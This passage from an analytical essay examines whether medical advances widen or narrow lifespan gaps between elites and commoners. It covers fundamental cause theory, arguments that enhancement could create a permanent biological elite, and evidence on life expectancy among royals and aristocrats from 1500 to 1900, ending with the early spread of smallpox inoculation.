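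The table compares people with urban registration to people who lived in urban areas but had rural registration. For each check-up, it shows how much shorter the wait from age 16 was for those with urban registration, as a percentage. If someone with rural registration waited 40 years for a first eye test, a similar person with urban registration would have waited about 31.

| Check-up | How widely it had spread | Reduction in waiting time |
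|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Widely | 10.7% |
| Blood test for glucose or cholesterol | Widely | 8.1% |
| Dental exam | Partly | 15.2% |
| Eye test | Partly | 21.7% |
| Breast screening | Little | 10.8% |
| Prostate cancer screening | Little | 6.7% |

The differences were largest for check-ups that were midway through spreading. This fits Rogers's S-shaped curves, in which the gap in use peaks partway through. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer services replace older ones as sources of inequality. They adjust for education and occupation, which registration itself affects, so the full advantage of urban registration is probably larger than they estimate.

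The study compares six different services rather than following one service through all its stages. Eye tests and dental exams may have large gaps because of how people pay for them rather than how far they have spread. The study also measures when people had check-ups, not whether they lived longer as a result. The head-start view predicts the same rise and fall for each service. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to show that the total gap in health stayed open as the older services reached everyone.

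### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

Critics object that the theory is hard to refute. If high-status people do worse on some measure of health, its defenders can say that those people used their resources for something else. Lutfey and Freese, who studied two diabetes clinics, called such competing goals "countervailing mechanisms". Some high-status patients managed their diabetes badly because they put their careers or staying thin first. The theory can allow for this as long as the pathways that favour the rich outweigh the others. That qualification is sensible, but if researchers can always find a competing goal after seeing the results, no result can refute the theory.

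The most obvious difficulty for the theory is that women generally have less money and power than men, yet live longer. Phelan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory would not predict this and suggest that men's risky behaviour in pursuit of masculine status may help explain it. The choice of measure poses a similar problem. *Re-examining the social gradient in health*, a study of Dutch men from 1850 to 1984, suggests that a gradient may appear at different times depending on how researchers measure health. This may well be true, but it lets defenders of the theory look for another measure whenever the first one shows no inequality.

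Phelan and colleagues concede that the objection is serious and say researchers should identify competing goals before they see the results. They also recommend testing the theory where privilege should not help, as in the comparison of preventable and less preventable deaths. A steep social gradient in deaths that nobody can prevent would count against the theory.

Some results of this kind count against the theory. *SES inequalities in cause-specific adult mortality* used individual records from Sweden for 1813 to 2014 and found that the gradient emerged at roughly the same time for preventable and non-preventable causes. The pattern was the same with a grouping of causes based on Phelan's, which suggests that a poor choice of groups does not explain it. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* examined deaths between 1991 and 2010 that good health care should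 prevent. Relative inequality in these deaths was not significantly different from relative inequality in all deaths. The theory predicts greater inequality in treatable deaths, so this result counts against it, even though universal care had not evened those deaths out.

The theory is therefore testable, and the evidence for it is mixed. The American evidence that new knowledge can create gradients is fairly strong. There is much weaker support for the claim that the privileged have always lived longer, whatever diseases were common, since the Swedish records show a clear advantage for both sexes only in the last 50 years. One Swedish result does fit the proposed stages well. High-status men at first had higher death rates from circulatory diseases than other men, then similar rates, and eventually lower ones.

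## The view that enhancement would create a permanent elite

The head-start view and fundamental cause theory both assume that commoners eventually get each treatment. Several writers think this may not be true of enhancement, in which case people who fell behind would never catch up.

People who hold this view can accept that past advances spread. In a summary of his book *Homo Deus*, which the blog An Anthology of Thought & Emotion (2017) reprints, the historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that most twentieth-century medical breakthroughs began with the rich and eventually reached everyone else, but he thinks the conditions that made this happen may be disappearing.

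### Silver's genetic aristocracy

The geneticist Lee Silver gave the best-known version of the argument in *Remaking Eden*, a book about the use of genetic technology in reproduction, which he calls reprogenetics. *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Silver, 1998) presents the book's central scenario as a report from the year 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich" and carry synthetic genes made in laboratories, and the rest are "Naturals".

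In the story, the GenRich begin as ordinary successful families. A bright scientist in the twenty-first century uses embryo selection and enhancement to have even brighter children, who do the same for theirs, and each generation adds new genes to those it inherited. Over the next two centuries, some Natural families pay to join the GenRich, but the genetic distance between the classes grows until hardly any can. The GenRich run the economy and the media, while state schools teach Naturals only what they need for low-paid work. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals. Eventually 90 percent of mixed couples are infertile, and scientists predict that the classes will be separate species by the end of the third millennium.

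Silver doubts that governments could prevent this. Nuclear weapons cost billions to develop, and governments control the materials for them. A reprogenetics clinic needs only small laboratory equipment and simple chemicals, and could operate as a small business in any country. In his scenario, parents create castes by trying to give their children happy and successful lives. He thinks Aldous Huxley was wrong to imagine a state breeding people into castes in *Brave New World*.

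His later writing is more cautious about timing. In Engelsberg Ideas' *What does the future of evolution look like?*, he thinks germline engineering, which alters genes in eggs, sperm or embryos, is unlikely to affect humanity in his lifetime. He describes himself as neither an advocate nor an opponent of it.

### The threat to equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about equal rights than about separate species. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature. He called this nature "Factor X" and described it as a combination of reason, emotion and moral choice. If some people engineered their children beyond it, he argued, the claim that everyone has equal rights would lose its factual basis. He wanted states to regulate biotechnology before that happened. In 2004, *Foreign Policy* magazine asked him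 to name the world's most dangerous idea, and he chose transhumanism, as Sorgner recalls in *Philosophies of Transhumanism*.

Nayef Al-Rodhan, who studies geopolitics at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly warns in *The “Sustainable History” Thesis* (2018) that enhancement could bring back the ranking of human beings by making superiority and inferiority look like facts. In extracts from his book in Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*, Harari calls medieval aristocrats' belief in their superior blood "pure fiction", but says future gaps in ability could be real.

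This contrast is too sharp for health. Privilege already gave English royals a bodily advantage, since they began to outlive commoners long before modern drugs existed. But that advantage depended on how and where a family lived and would not have survived a fall into poverty, whereas an engineered one might.

### Four premises

The scenarios combine four claims, any of which could be true or false without the others.

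| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Past medicine brought the sick up to normal, whereas enhancement has no upper limit | How quickly protection against smallpox spread among healthy people; whether adult lifespan gaps closed after child deaths became rare |
| A longer life lets people accumulate wealth and hold office for longer | Records of inheritance and taxation; how long leaders stay in power |
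| Genetic changes pass to children | The genetics of intelligence and lifespan; marriage between classes; the price of fertility treatment |
| Elites supported mass medicine because they needed healthy soldiers and workers | Whether public health spending rose with conscription and factory work; how states treat people who neither fight nor work |

Even with no upper limit on gains, an elite would be permanent only if something stopped commoners from following. Otherwise, the elite could keep gaining while commoners followed a fixed number of years behind, which produces the constant gap of *g* × *L*. Wealth and office could prevent this by giving the elite control over who gets treatment. Inherited genes could do so by making the advantage hard to acquire after birth, and automation could do so by removing the elite's reasons to share.

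### Enhancement without an upper limit

Harari calls healing the sick an egalitarian project because doctors assume a normal standard of health and try to bring everyone up to it. Upgrading the healthy has no such standard, so he calls it elitist. In a passage of *Homo Deus* that Eliason quotes, he writes that modern medicine has saved people from early death but has not lengthened the natural human lifespan "by a single year". This is true of the maximum lifespan at most, since people who reach 80 now live longer on average than those who reached 80 a century ago.

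The line between healing and upgrading is also less clear than Harari implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* gives the example of surgery to strengthen an ankle, which is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Developers can therefore almost always find a medical use to justify testing and selling a product. An enhancement sold this way might spread as other treatments have, at least among patients.

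Vaccination is a harder case for Harari because it gives healthy people added resistance to disease. By his definition it seems to be an upgrade, yet it became one of the most widely shared medical advances. His argument still holds if the important difference is whether a benefit has a ceiling. A richer person can't buy much more immunity to smallpox than a vaccine provides, but someone with a better memory or a longer life could still want more.

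He also describes upgrading as an attempt to give some people an edge over others. Such an edge is a positional advantage, a benefit that disappears when everyone has the same thing. People who paid for one would have a reason to keep it exclusive, or to buy the next one once others had it. This applies to intelligence in a competition for jobs, but much less to lifespan, because 30 more healthy years are worth having even if everyone gets them.

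### Longer lives and longer careers

Al-Rodhan (2025), in *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality*, expects older elites to keep authority longer, which could prevent younger people from replacing them. Harari asks readers of *Homo Deus* to imagine a 120-year-old boss who formed his ideas when Victoria was queen and plans to stay in the job for another few decades. He also asks whether they would mind having Vladimir Putin around for another ninety years, according to *Planet of the Apps* (2016), a Financial Times review of the book.

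Giving everyone the treatment would not fully prevent a permanent elite. If everyone lived to 150, rich and poor would have the same lifespan, but the first people to benefit could still own most of the property and hold the best posts when their great-grandchildren started work. The elite would then be partly an age group, which term limits and compulsory retirement would address more directly than cheaper medicine.

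Longer lives would probably affect who holds office more than who holds wealth, because families can already keep wealth together by leaving it to their heirs, while most elected leaders and chief executives can't choose a child to succeed them. Death has been one of the few limits on how long a dictator can rule.

### Enhancements that pass to children

This premise applies to far fewer technologies than the others. A drug that slows ageing does not change the genes a patient passes on, so each generation would have to buy it again. Only changes to eggs, sperm or embryos are inherited, and even these are diluted if enhanced people have children with unenhanced ones. Silver's castes therefore depend on GenRich families marrying each other and adding enhancements in every generation.

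They also depend on price. Beliefnet's *the dawn of a second human species* (2000) reports that Silver expected reprogenetics to remain expensive as far into the future as he could see. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that bans would fail because a clinic needs so little equipment. If small businesses anywhere could offer the service, competition should push the price down, and a Natural couple in 2250 could buy in one step the enhancements that GenRich families had accumulated over two centuries. Silver could reply that a service can be cheap compared with a nuclear programme and still cost more than most families can afford, but his scenario requires that to stay true for three hundred years.

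The prediction of separate species is the weakest part of Silver's argument. The infertile couples are invented, and he supports the prediction by comparing it to the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, which he says took a million generations, and to dog breeding, which turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within about a hundred. But those breeds are still one species and can interbreed, so selection changed their bodies and behaviour quickly without creating a barrier to reproduction. A hereditary class doesn't need such a barrier, since aristocracies lasted for centuries through marriage customs and property law.

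### Harari on soldiers and workers

Harari attributes mass medicine to self-interest. In a talk about his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) pointed out that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built hospitals, schools and sewers for ordinary people. He argues that they did so because a strong army and economy required millions of healthy soldiers and workers. In his summary of the book, he gives the British and Japanese elites of 1914 the same motive for vaccinating the poor and improving the slums.

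He then argues that this need is ending. The best armies now rely on small numbers of professionals with drones and cyberweapons, so by 2017 he considered most people militarily useless. AI could make most people useless in the civilian economy too. New jobs may well appear, but he sees no guarantee that humans would do them better than computers.

People who are no longer needed would also lose the power to demand care. In an essay reprinted as Madan's *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, Harari gives the example of Britain's lorry, bus and taxi drivers, who can shut down the transport system by striking. If one corporation controlled the software for every self-driving vehicle, its owners would have that power instead. In a 2015 discussion with Harari about whether the mass of unneeded people might rebel, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed that people without work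 can still kill. Harari answered that medieval peasant uprisings had all failed, and that the masses became powerful only when armies and factories depended on them.

His conclusion is more qualified than his phrase "the useless class" suggests. He writes that the state would lose "at least some of the incentive" to invest in people's health. He thinks countries with a long welfare tradition, such as Britain and Sweden, may go on caring for people they don't need, although goodwill could run out in a crisis. He is more worried about India, China, South Africa and Brazil, where many people still lack good health care and the elite might prefer to upgrade a few million rich people. He calls these outcomes possibilities rather than forecasts.

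The argument combines a claim about why elites paid for mass medicine, a forecast about automation, and an inference that elites will provide less care when they need people less. The inference could fail even if Harari is right about both history and automation. Machines that replaced workers could also replace much of the labour in medicine and make treatment very cheap. An elite with only a weak reason to provide care might still provide it if the cost fell faster than its interest in paying.

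### Citizens with different lifespans

In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (*AMA Journal of Ethics*, 2025), Michael Blake gives another reason why the rich might become less willing to share. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a stable democracy needs citizens who take one another's interests seriously and sometimes accept less than they could get. People have to learn and practise this, and Blake thinks it is easier when their lives follow a similar course, which he calls "narrative similarity". For example, rich and poor alike expect to turn 30 and 50, and have similarly mixed feelings about it.

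Suppose a treatment raises average lifespan from 80 to 160 years and mostly rich people get it. At 50, a poor person would have 30 years left and a rich one would have 110. Choosing a career or a partner would be a different kind of decision for each. Blake cites research suggesting that wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on moral failings, or even on something like a biological difference. A real biological difference could strengthen that tendency and make it harder for the rich to see the poor as fellow citizens.

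If Blake is right, a lifespan gap could help sustain itself, because unequal access would weaken the public support needed to end it. But the research he cites is about attitudes to poverty, not lifespan. In most countries women outlive men by several years, and this doesn't seem to make the sexes regard each other as alien, so a modest gap may have little effect. Blake's example is a gap of 80 years, which has no close historical precedent. He doesn't regard his argument as a decisive reason to reject life extension.

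### Buchanan's reply

The philosopher Allen Buchanan accepts that unequal access could be dangerous but sees it as a familiar problem. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2015), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, argue that when a powerful innovation doesn't spread widely, people who have it can dominate and exclude those who don't. On this view, the inequality is unjust mainly for that reason, and the remedy is faster diffusion. They propose a new international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would offer prizes and grants for beneficial inventions. If a patented invention spread too slowly, the institute could license other manufacturers to produce it and compensate the patent holder.

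Buchanan also answers Fukuyama in his book *Beyond Humanity?*, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Beyond Humanity* outlines. In a chapter on the moral status of enhanced people, he treats equal status as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and answer for it meets the threshold, and greater intelligence doesn't raise their status further. People already differ a lot in ability without having different basic rights. This is a good reply to the claim that equal rights would lose their basis, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would keep respecting those rights.

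Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions about markets. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* observes that critics of enhancement often assume parents will decide alone and a free market will distribute the technology, even though states successfully regulate education and public health. In passages from *Remaking Eden* collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, for example, Silver predicts that "the global marketplace will reign supreme". A hereditary class looks much less likely if public health services offer the same enhancements to everyone.

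The deeper disagreement is about whether governments would want to spread the benefits of enhancement. Buchanan's institute would need states to create it, fund it and enforce its decisions. Harari worries that states may lose interest in people they don't need, and Al-Rodhan that long-lived elites may keep control of those states, though he shares Buchanan's hope that good governance could spread the benefits. Both positions could be right at different times. An institute founded while ordinary people still had bargaining power might survive after they lost it, but one proposed later might never find enough support.

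Faster diffusion also works better for some technologies than for others. Licensing can lower the price of a drug that other factories know how to make, but embryo editing can't be given to people who have already been born. Even a free, universal programme would therefore leave the existing population without that advantage for life.

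## Royals and aristocrats, 1500 to 1900

British royals and aristocrats held wealth and power for centuries and left unusually good records of their births and deaths, so they are a useful historical comparison for predictions of a future biological elite. Until about 1700, they usually lived no longer than ordinary people, and the royals lived much shorter lives. Those born in the 1700s gained a large lead in life expectancy at birth, which still existed among those born in the late 1800s. It is less clear how much of this lead came from better medicine.

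### When the royal lead opened

David and colleagues compared about a hundred royals with two groups of ordinary people: the population of England and the people of 26 mostly rural parishes that the historian E. A. Wrigley and colleagues had studied. The table gives life expectancy in years for men and women together.

| Born | Royals at birth | England at birth | Royals at 25 | Parishes at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
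| 1500–1599 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 24.8 | no data |
| 1600–1699 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 30.3 | 35.5 |
| 1700–1799 | 49.5 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 35.9 |

Royals born in the 1600s had a life expectancy at birth about eight years below that of the country as a whole and ten years below that of the parishes. For royals born in the 1700s, it was 12.5 years above the country's and almost nine years above the parishes'. Johansson says royal life expectancy rose from 24.7 to 49.4 years between the two centuries, but 24.7 seems to be the figure for the 1500s. The correct figure for the 1600s is only about a year higher.

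To make the national period figures more comparable with the royal cohort figures, David and colleagues averaged them over the years when most of each royal group was alive, roughly 1758 to 1829 for men born in the 1700s. They call this a crude approximation, but a lead of 12 years is too large for the method to explain.

The royal lead in life expectancy almost disappears among adults. Royals born in the 1700s who reached 25 could expect slightly fewer further years than villagers of the same age. In an overlapping group born between 1650 and 1749, royal adults were ahead by only 1.2 years. Nearly all of the eighteenth-century lead therefore came from better survival in childhood.

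Of every 1,000 royal children born in the 1600s, 581 died before the age of five, compared with about 255 in the village parishes. Among children born in the 1700s, the royal rate fell to 86 per 1,000, while the parish rate stayed at about 266. The later royal rate is based on three deaths among 35 children. If those children had faced the same risk as the village children, the chance of so few deaths would have been less than 1 percent.

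That calculation treats each child as a separate case, but siblings share parents, homes and doctors. All 22 royal children born between 1650 and 1699 were children of James II or his daughter Queen Anne, and half died in their first year. Of the 18 born between 1750 and 1799, 15 were children of Queen Charlotte, the wife of George III, and none of hers died in infancy. The nine royal children born between 1600 and 1649 died at about the same rate as children in English towns. Much of the contrast between the two centuries may therefore reflect one family's bad luck or poor health and another's good fortune.

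The royals' lead also began earlier when they are compared with people in the same city. Royals spent much of the year in or near London, where life expectancy at birth in the seventeenth century was 20 years or less, about six years below that of royals. Londoners' life expectancy had risen to about 26 years by 1750–80, and even the city's prosperous Quakers had only about 28 late in the eighteenth century. By then, royal life expectancy was more than 20 years higher than that of either group. Privilege probably protected royals in the 1600s too, but this doesn't show in comparisons with national averages because most English people lived in healthier villages.

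Johansson argues that royal men began to live longer before royal children did. Men born in the 1600s who reached 25 and escaped a violent death lived to 64 on average, whereas villagers of both sexes who reached 25 lived to about 60. But the royal average comes from only seven men, whose ages at death varied so much that a reasonable margin of error for the average runs from 54 to 74. These figures therefore can't show that royal men outlived villagers.

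Johansson rejects the explanation that only the toughest royal boys survived such a dangerous childhood, because childhood was just as deadly for royals in the 1500s, yet the men who survived it died younger. This is a good argument, though it again compares very small groups.

### The treatments Johansson credits

The clearest example of the expensive new knowledge that Johansson credits is the treatment of malaria, which was common in marshy parts of England. Cinchona bark from Peru, which contains quinine, quickly relieved the fevers. The apothecary Robert Talbor used it in a secret remedy that cured Charles II, who knighted him. Because the bark was so expensive, dishonest apothecaries sold cherry bark in its place, and only patients who could pay the best suppliers were sure of getting the real drug.

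Oranges had a similar history. By the early 1600s English doctors were recommending them for scurvy, and rich families built heated glasshouses to grow their own. As late as 1800 most Londoners could not afford to eat citrus fruit regularly, and poor patients still came to the city's hospitals with leg ulcers, a common symptom of scurvy. The urban poor lagged the elite by almost two centuries in getting this remedy.

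The diet of the rich had made them more vulnerable to scurvy. Doctors had noticed that severe diarrhoea was more common in spring, when people began eating fresh produce again, so they advised patients to avoid fruit and vegetables. Only the wealthy could afford to live on meat and white bread instead. Part of the benefit they later got from oranges came from reversing the harm this diet had done.

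Johansson also credits ipecacuanha, a Brazilian drug for severe diarrhoea, and the physician Thomas Sydenham's practice of keeping fever patients in cool, airy rooms instead of hot, closed ones. She thinks mercury and guaiacum, a Caribbean tree bark, slowed syphilis but did not cure it. Surgeons got better at managing difficult births, and doctors urged their patients to drink less, exercise and keep their homes cleaner. Royal children also received smallpox inoculation from the 1720s.

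English royals fled the plague so successfully that none died of it after 1500, but other infections kept their life expectancy very low for another century or more. This supports Johansson's claim that they lacked knowledge rather than food or money.

Her strongest evidence is that royal men gained first, then women, then infants and children, which is roughly the order in which doctors took an interest in them. Ideas about modesty limited how closely male doctors could examine women, and specialised treatment of children began only in the late 1600s. Better food or housing would probably have helped everyone in the palace at about the same time.

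Repeated pregnancy may be another reason why women gained later. No English queen died in childbirth in the 1600s or 1700s, but many had one pregnancy after another, and David and colleagues suspect this damaged their health. Queen Anne had 13 stillbirths. Pregnancy can't be the whole explanation, since Queen Charlotte had 15 children and became the first British queen to live past 70.

Johansson compares British kings with the rulers of Japan, who did not receive Western medical care until the late nineteenth century. The average age at death of English kings rose from 61 for those born in the 1600s to 74 for those born in the 1700s. Among Japan's emperors it fell from 50 to 41, and among its shoguns, or military rulers, from 53 to 46. Her theory predicts this pattern, but each average covers only four to seven men, and Japan differed from England in many ways besides medicine.

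The biggest gap in Johansson's case is that she can't show which royals received which treatments. She asked to search the royal archives for records of children's illnesses, but individual scholars aren't allowed to. Her reasoning is also partly circular. She acknowledges that early modern medicine mixed useful, useless and harmful innovations, but argues that the useful ones must have outweighed the rest because the elite began to live longer. She then uses the medicine to explain the longer lives. Cinchona and oranges do work, so some benefit is very likely, but nobody knows how many years they added.

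### Nobles and scholars across Europe

Larger groups make it easier to date the change, though most of these studies don't include commoners and so can't measure elites' lead over them. The demographer Sigmund Peller collected data on about 8,500 members of Europe's ruling families, and Johansson reproduces his figures. Men who reached 15 could expect another 30 years if they were born in the 1600s and another 40 if they were born in the 1700s. Women gained less, going from 36 to 40 years. In a sample this size, a few unusual families can't explain such a large rise. This suggests that ruling men began to live longer as adults, though mostly a century later than Johansson's dates for English royals.

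*Longevity and the Rise of the West* (Cummins, 2014) uses online family trees to study 121,524 European nobles who lived between 800 and 1800 and died at 20 or older. Their average age at death rose from about 50 to 55 around 1400 and rose again around 1650. They also seem to have died at a lower rate than the general population during the Black Death, which would mean rank gave some protection long before modern medicine.

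Fewer battle deaths explain part of the increase. Cummins looked for days on which improbably many nobles died and matched the largest clusters to battles, such as Agincourt in 1415. He estimates that about 30 percent of noble men died in battle before 1550 and less than 5 percent afterwards. If, for example, men killed in battle died at 35 and other men at 56, reducing the share killed from 30 to 5 percent would raise the average age at death by about five years, even if health did not improve.

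The 30 percent may be too high, because a death in a famous battle was more likely than a death at home to be recorded with an exact date. Peller found that only 4 to 6 percent of men in medieval ruling families died violently, although rulers may have taken fewer risks than the nobles who fought for them. In any case, the decline in battle deaths came a century too early to explain the rise around 1650. Among English royals, leaving out violent deaths barely changes the trend.

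A more general weakness of family trees is that people enter them for different reasons. Some were born into a great family, and others did something memorable or died in a notable way. Stelter, de la Croix and Myrskylä (2021), in *Leaders and Laggards in Life Expectancy Among European Scholars*, avoided this by studying university teachers and members of scientific academies in the Netherlands and the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe. They counted each person's years only from first appointment. Their full sample has 33,498 scholars, of whom 27,842 had good enough dates for the main estimates.

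Scholars' life expectancy began a lasting rise only in the middle of the eighteenth century. It had fallen sharply between about 1620 and 1650, probably because of the Thirty Years' War, and then recovered. Stelter and colleagues point out that researchers whose data start during the war could mistake this recovery for the start of a lasting improvement. They also consider the rise that Cummins found around 1400 very uncertain, since it appears only in Britain and Ireland.

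Two of their findings bear on Johansson's theory. Life expectancy rose first among members of scientific academies, an elite among scholars, which fits the idea that status gave early access to something useful. But professors of medicine gained later than other scholars, although they should have been among the first to learn of any new treatment. This was probably because they caught infections from patients and, without germ theory, did not know how to avoid them. So medical knowledge before the late nineteenth century was probably too weak to outweigh a large difference in exposure to disease, though it could still have helped patients who had both good doctors and clean homes.

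### Breastfeeding as a rival explanation

The elite's lead in life expectancy at birth came mainly from fewer child deaths, and Kendall and colleagues doubt that medicine was the main reason fewer children died. They think aristocratic families had been harming their children by employing wet nurses. Breastfeeding suppresses fertility, so mothers who gave their babies to a nurse became pregnant again sooner, sometimes almost every year. Short gaps between births raise the risk of death for infants and young children.

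In the mid-eighteenth century the physician William Cadogan published advice urging mothers to breastfeed, and the practice became fashionable among the rich. Deaths among young ducal children fell steeply at about the same time. If breastfeeding was the reason, a useful practice had spread up to the elite from poor women, who had long breastfed because they could not afford a wet nurse.

Kendall and colleagues support their case with deaths at ages 5 to 14, when infant feeding should matter less. Ducal boys died less often than other boys in every period the researchers examined, from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. Ducal girls also died less often than other girls, except among those born between 1725 and 1749. Ducal children's survival did not show the sudden improvement after 1750 that one would expect if new medicines available only to the rich had begun to save lives. Kendall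 and colleagues attribute the steady advantage to better food, less crowding, cleaner surroundings and the ability to leave during epidemics.

This is evidence against Deaton's view that the rich had no effective way to lengthen their lives before 1750. But the ducal records miss some deaths under the age of ten, so part of the apparent advantage at ages five to nine may not be real. For the same reason, ducal children under five probably died at even higher rates than the figures show.

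Breastfeeding also fits poorly with the timing of the decline in deaths. Deaths among young ducal boys began to fall with those born in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, decades before Cadogan's advice. Royal families kept their wet nurses well into the eighteenth century, yet deaths in the first year of life fell from 419 to 29 per 1,000 between the two centuries. David and colleagues are unsure whether wet-nursing harmed royal babies.

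Johansson's explanation of the fall in royal death rates is also incomplete. Inoculation probably prevented few deaths in the first year of life, when most of the fall occurred, and she concedes that the other medical breakthroughs responsible "remain obscure". Better general care of babies is a reasonable guess. Cousin marriage may have made aristocratic children frailer, but it remained common long after their death rates fell, so it can't explain the fall.

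Breastfeeding is therefore a plausible cause of part of the ducal improvement after 1750, but it doesn't explain the earlier fall in mortality among ducal boys or the fall among royals. It also has little bearing on Johansson's claim about men, because Kendall and colleagues did not compare adults. The best evidence that elite adults began to live longer comes from the much larger groups that Peller and Cummins studied, but neither study can show how much of the increase was due to doctors.

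### Whether the lead was 8 years or 20

Estimates of the aristocracy's lead in lifespan in the mid-nineteenth century appear to conflict. Johansson cites the demographer T. H. Hollingsworth's study of British peers' families, which put the lead at 8 years in 1838–54, smaller than it had been. Overcoming Bias' *Historical Heresy* quotes Deaton, who cites work by the historian Bernard Harris that put ducal families about 20 years ahead by 1850–74. If both numbers measured the same thing, the lead more than doubled in about 20 years.

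The figures behind the 20-year gap almost certainly aren't directly comparable. According to Kendall and colleagues, comparisons such as Harris's rely mainly on Hollingsworth's figures for aristocrats and Wrigley's for the country. Hollingsworth's figure for 1850–74 covers people born in those years, many of whom lived into the 1920s or later. Wrigley's figures are based on death rates in each period, so they leave out the later fall in death rates. Some of the gap therefore reflects a fall in death rates that also benefited commoners born in the same years.

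Johansson gives other figures that show how easily this mixture produces a large gap. Aristocratic women born between 1875 and 1899 had a life expectancy of 66.7 years, again about 20 years more than the figure for England and Wales, which was 47 in 1900. But ordinary girls born in those years lived longer on average than the death rates of 1900 implied, and the national figure includes men, who tended to die younger than women in every class.

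The 8-year estimate probably compares aristocrats with the general population over the same years. An official English life table used deaths from exactly 1838 to 1854, so Hollingsworth seems to have calculated aristocratic death rates for that period.

The two estimates may also cover different people. Deaton refers to ducal families, while the 8-year figure appears to come from Hollingsworth's study of the whole peerage, which includes lower ranks such as barons. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Kendall and colleagues take the life expectancies they call ducal from a Hollingsworth paper on peerage families in general.

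Eight years is the better estimate of the gap at one date. The gap between aristocrats and commoners both born around 1860 could have been larger, but measuring it would require a cohort figure for commoners. The two estimates don't show that the aristocrats' lead was growing.

### How long ordinary people took to catch up

Hollingsworth estimated that by the end of the eighteenth century, aristocrats had a life expectancy that the country as a whole would take another century to reach. The figures for royals show a similar lag. Royals born in the 1700s lived an average of 49.5 years, and their average year of death was around 1801. England and Wales had a life expectancy of 47 years in 1900 and probably passed 49.5 soon afterwards.

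The lag later shortened. Johansson reports that the average woman in England and Wales reached a life expectancy of 66.7 years about 50 years after aristocratic women born between 1875 and 1899 did. She doesn't specify whether the average woman's figure is for a cohort or a period. If it is a period figure, the lag by year of birth was shorter than 50 years, because cohort life expectancy was higher than period life expectancy.

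On that reading, the lag shortened because ordinary people began to gain very quickly, not because the elite stopped gaining. National life expectancy would have had to rise from 47 years in 1900 to almost 67 by the late 1930s, or roughly half a year annually. Child mortality in the general population did not begin to fall until at least the mid-nineteenth century, about a hundred years after it fell among dukes.

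Bognar's estimate of almost two hundred years makes sense if the count starts with the longer lives of elite adults in the mid-1600s, but starting with the fall in elite child deaths in the 1700s gives about a century.

These records meet the weak test of diffusion, but they do not meet the strong one by 1900. Life expectancy at birth was 12.5 years higher for royals born in the 1700s than for commoners, and about 8 years higher for aristocrats in the mid-nineteenth century. Because these are different elites, the smaller gap is only a rough sign of narrowing. There is also no good comparison of adult aristocrats and commoners through the nineteenth century. If the gap at birth came mostly from child deaths, it could have closed as more poor children survived, even if rich adults were pulling further ahead.

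## How smallpox protection spread from courts to villages

Most of the lead in lifespan that royals and aristocrats gained in the 1700s came from fewer deaths in childhood, and smallpox was a leading cause of those deaths. *The decline of adult smallpox in eighteenth-century London* (Davenport, Schwarz and Boulton, 2011) calls it probably the most lethal disease in Britain at the time. It killed between a seventh and a quarter of the people who caught it, and survivors were immune for life. Doctors couldn't cure it, but they learned to prevent it, first by inoculation and later by vaccination. British royals were inoculated in the 1720s, and the world's last natural case was in 1977.

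### Inoculation as a luxury

Inoculation meant deliberately giving a healthy person smallpox by putting matter from a patient's pustule into a cut in the arm. This usually caused a much milder illness than catching the disease naturally, for reasons still not fully understood, and it gave the same immunity. But some people became seriously ill and died, and anyone inoculated could infect others until they recovered.

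Others used inoculation before European elites did. In *Mixed Blessing*, the historian Robert Dimsdale describes folk versions in China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, whose husband had been the British ambassador in Constantinople, brought the practice into fashion in Britain by having her children inoculated.

European doctors then made inoculation, a simple procedure, long and expensive. *Fire with Fire* (Bennett, 2020) describes how, in 1757, a surgeon treated eight-year-old Edward Jenner, who later introduced vaccination. The surgeon bled him, gave him purgatives and cut deeply into his arm, and Jenner then stayed in a stable with other infected patients until he recovered. According to *The Key to Success* (Skold, 2000), Swedish doctors put patients on a strict diet for two weeks before inoculation and visited them daily for two weeks afterwards. They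 did this partly to protect themselves, because their profession had only recently gained some prestige and they feared losing it if a patient died. Few families could pay for a month of medical attention.

Even people who could easily afford inoculation were slow to adopt it. Bennett estimates that no more than a few thousand people in the western world had undergone it by 1740. The French royal family adopted it only in 1774, half a century after the British, when Louis XV had died of smallpox. In Vienna, the disease killed a daughter and a daughter-in-law of Empress Maria Theresa in 1767 and scarred the empress. She sent to London for an inoculator the following year. These families had delayed because inoculation was risky and their physicians doubted that the risk was worth taking.

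The rich often let poor children take the risk first. Before Jan Ingenhousz inoculated the imperial family, he spent the summer inoculating groups of charity children in a house near the Schönbrunn Palace. British surgeons gained much of their experience by inoculating enslaved people on ships and Caribbean plantations. So the argument that rich early users test new treatments for everyone else is only partly true of inoculation.

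### Bernoulli's calculation and d'Alembert's objection

In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli presented the French Academy of Sciences with a calculation of how much longer people would live without smallpox. He assumed that each year the disease infects one in eight people who have not yet had it, and kills one in eight of those it infects. If nothing else killed them first, a share of 1 − e^(−*x*/8) would have caught smallpox by age *x*, and an eighth of that share would have died of it. By age ten, 71 percent would have had smallpox and 9 percent would have died of it.

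Bernoulli removed smallpox deaths from a life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had compiled for the city of Breslau. This raised the calculated life expectancy at birth from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

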